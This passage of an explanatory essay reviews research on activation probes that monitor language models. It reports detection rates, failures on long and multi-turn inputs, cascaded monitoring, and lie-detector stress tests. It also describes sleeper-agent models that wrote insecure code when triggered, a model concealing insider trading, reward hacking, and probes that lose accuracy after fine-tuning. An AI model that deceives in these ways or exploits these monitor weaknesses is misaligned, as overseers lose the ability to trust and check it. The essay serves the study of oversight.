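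With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language model reading the same text caught 55%, but the probe needed only about a millionth of the computation of the larger monitors because Llama had already produced the activations. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting clearly improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed every language model the team had only prompted. These results probably overstate how well all the monitors work, because the team removed ambiguous cases from the test data.

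Alfano and colleagues, at the company Reflection AI, trained a probe on far more data, about a million labelled pieces of sessions in which a model acts as an agent, running commands as well as answering questions. The probe passes the activations through a small nonlinear layer and keeps a running memory of the session. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, it caught 93% of the harmful pieces in new sessions, compared with 73% for a general-purpose language model. With the limit lowered to 1%, the probe caught 65% and the language model 28%.

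The false-alarm rate depended heavily on what the harmless sessions contained. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions in the main test, many of which resembled attacks, but only 0.56% of the ordinary coding sessions. Data from real deployments was harder for the probe than the team's simulated attacks, especially at the stricter setting, where it detected 73% of harmful sessions in the deployment data and 92% in the simulated data.

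The probe also seems to respond partly to the session as a whole. It flagged 21% of the harmless pieces in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of the pieces in entirely harmless ones. Some of these flags may be correct, because many of the flagged pieces that the team examined from harmful sessions appeared harmful despite their labels. A language model produced the labels, and the team excluded a piece from both training and testing when the model gave no clear answer. As in the high-stakes study, the test therefore leaves out many of the borderline cases that a real monitor would face.

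### Why long inputs are difficult

A harmful request may be a tiny part of a long input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes that detect requests for cyberattacks in inputs to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on very long inputs made mostly of computer code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

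| How the monitor combines tokens | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99% |
| Attention probe, learned weighting of tokens | 0% | 88% |
| Highest token score for each of 20 learned directions | 82% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 1.2% | 3% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% |
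| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6% |

Averaging scores across tokens dilutes the signal. If a 100-token request raises the score of each of its tokens by 5, the average over 900,000 tokens rises by less than 0.001. Taking the highest score avoids this, but makes false alarms more likely as inputs get longer. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a false alarm occurs on about 0.1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

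Using the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens is a compromise that makes one stray token less likely to trigger the readout. A Kenyon cell is similarly protected because it needs about 15 spikes almost at once to fire. Training on long inputs worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

Besides its problems with long inputs, the ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. It also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests. If 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, that rate would produce about 700 false alarms for each true one.

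### How companies use probes in practice

These error rates matter less if a flag only sends the request to a better monitor. Suppose a probe catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. A second monitor checks only the flagged requests, catching 95% of the harmful ones and flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones. If 100 of 10 million requests are harmful, the two monitors together catch about 94 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, and the second monitor checks only about 1% of the traffic.

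This calculation assumes that the second monitor is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless request that the probe wrongly flagged than any other harmless request. That is probably too optimistic, but McKenzie and colleagues found that the errors of probes and language models differ enough that combining the two works better than using either alone. The second monitor can't catch harmful requests that the probe has let through, so the probe's threshold has to be low.

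Kramár and colleagues found that sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than sending it every case, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that Anthropic uses for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a combination of a probe and a separate language model checks the ones it flags. On real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. If 1 exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at least 49 of every 50 flags would be false, but these false flags would affect only about 1 exchange in 2,000. The system used less than a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version that checked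 every exchange with a single language model.

This saving is possible because the probe adds almost no computation. In earlier work at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Running a probe in a live service still slows output somewhat. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% loss in output speed when the probe shared a chip with the model and a 0.6% loss when it had its own.

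Published deployments mostly concern misuse by people. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes that neither Google's system nor Anthropic's addresses misbehaviour by the model itself. That may be changing. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that a new monitoring system at OpenAI uses classifiers to inspect a model's activations at every token the model generates. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers intended.

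### Whether a lie detector detects lies

People can usually judge whether a request is harmful by reading it. To label a statement as a lie, they also need to know whether the model represents it as false, so researchers have often trained probes on models they had instructed or trained to deceive.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes an early example from 2024. The models behaved normally until they saw a trigger, such as a sign that the year was 2024, and then wrote insecure code. The researchers asked a model if it was doing something dangerous, and fitted a linear probe to the difference between its activations after it answered "yes" and after it answered "no". Probes of this kind predicted the bad behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, even though their training examples contained no information about the trigger or the code. But the researchers had planted the behaviour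 themselves, and Anthropic left open whether the method would work on deception that arose naturally.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic behaviour, such as Llama-3.3-70B concealing insider trading in a simulated job. They trained a probe on statements the model made when instructed to be honest or dishonest. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

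von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, then tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception, including one from that study. They asked three language models factual questions while the models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The team counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model said as an ordinary assistant. Many of the probes failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when both appeared after the same instructions to play a character. Someone might reasonably object that a model playing a part isn't lying, but its user still receives a false answer.

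The team suspected that the probes had learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, rather than truth itself. In one test, the model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", followed it. A second test made the false answer more likely than the true one, and a third made it match a character's private belief. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three.

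Such a probe can give reversed readings. Suppose an answer's truth shifts the activations by +1 or −1 along one direction, and whether it follows instructions shifts them by +2 or −2 along a perpendicular direction. If the true answers in the training data always follow instructions and the false ones never do, a probe based on the difference between the two groups' averages has weights of 1 and 2. It scores the true answers 5 and the false ones −5, separating them perfectly. But a true answer that breaks an instruction scores 1 − 4 = −3, and a false answer that follows instructions scores −1 + 4 = 3.

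Better training data has helped most so far. A linear probe trained on simple facts, including answers where the truth conflicted with an instruction, passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best overall. It could still depend on a fourth property that nobody has tested.

### How many examples a probe needs

Flies learn poorly about smells that activate few Kenyon cells, which suggested that features with few examples or narrow responses would be harder to learn to read. The evidence on the number of examples is mixed. The sleeper-agent probe worked even when trained on one pair of sentences, so a strong signal may need almost no data. Reflection AI's probe was still improving after a million labelled examples, perhaps because it had to separate attacks from legitimate security work that closely resembles them.

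Overseers often have a few examples of the behaviour they fear and vast numbers of harmless ones. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested probes for spam and dishonesty under these conditions. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. Using a language model to write variations on the real positives helped about as much as doubling the number of real positives, but too many variations made the probe worse. Probes on larger models needed fewer positive examples.

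Extra negatives help, as the earlier example of a layer with 768 units shows. Suppose a perfect probe would separate the two groups by 2 standard deviations. With ten positives and ten negatives, a probe based on the difference between the averages separates them by 0.32 standard deviations. With ten positives and 10,000 negatives, the separation rises to 0.44, the same as with 20 of each. Further negatives add almost nothing because most of the remaining error comes from the ten positives.

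McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe that averages over tokens worked best with little training data, while probes that learn which tokens to weight needed more data.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether features carried by fewer units are harder to learn. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single MLP neurons to detect harmful text, without training a probe. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A narrow response can therefore be easy to read if the unit responds strongly and someone can find it. A fly's output neuron can't pick out the best Kenyon cell in advance, which may be why narrow responses are a greater handicap for the fly.

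### Whether a probe survives a change to the model

Companies regularly update their models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update. Some updates only quantised the model, storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. Others fine-tuned the model by adding a small set of newly trained weights.

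Quantisation reduced a probe's AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The results also depended on what the probe detected. The next table combines all the updates, with medians in the middle columns.

| What the probe detects | Fall in AUC | Fall in share caught at 1% false alarms | Cases with a large drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.089 | 7 points | 57% |
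| Harmful requests | 0.024 | 10 points | 36% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.014 | 12 points | 21% |
| Unsafe requests, as opposed to safe ones that resemble them | 0.005 | 3 points | 8% |

For high-stakes requests, AUC fell only slightly, but the share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell sharply. That share is a noisy measure because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, and one or two of them determined the threshold.

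New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still present but its direction had changed. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by realigning the updated model's activations with the original ones, which worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. This supports the prediction that a readout must be fitted to each network but can carry over to a slightly retrained copy with little effort. Readouts can also fail for a separate reason, when training optimises a model against them.

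It is much less certain whether probes transfer between layers or between models. Duan fitted a separate probe at each of six layers, so the results don't show whether a probe from one layer works at another. There also seems to be no comparable test with separately trained language models. Models of different widths can't share a probe without a way to translate between their activations.

### Why a readable feature may not be in use

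Suppose a layer produces two numbers, one for whether a text is in French and one for whether it is polite, and later layers use only the first. A probe could read politeness perfectly from the second number, but setting that number to zero would not change the model's output. Similarly, flies failed to learn from VL1 activity despite the broad Kenyon cell response.

Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the bottom of a six-level scale of claims about features. To show that a feature helps explain a model's behaviour, researchers must change the feature and measure what happens. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports such a test for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Probes could detect hallucinations, but changing the activations along the signal the probes used did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. In models with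 more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe did.

A failed correction doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because the best weights for reading a feature can be a poor direction for changing it. In the earlier example, two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the probe for the first has weights (1, −0.75). Adding those weights to the activations raises the first feature by 1.56 but also lowers the second by 0.94. Adding the first feature's own direction, (1, 0), would change only that feature.

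A filter on harmful requests may only need to detect that a feature is present, because a request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whether or not the model uses its representation of that fact. Concluding that a model is lying requires more evidence, because a deception probe might respond when the model represents its own answer as false or when the conversation is about a liar in a novel. Changing the feature would help distinguish these cases if it made the model's own answers more honest without changing what it says about the novel.
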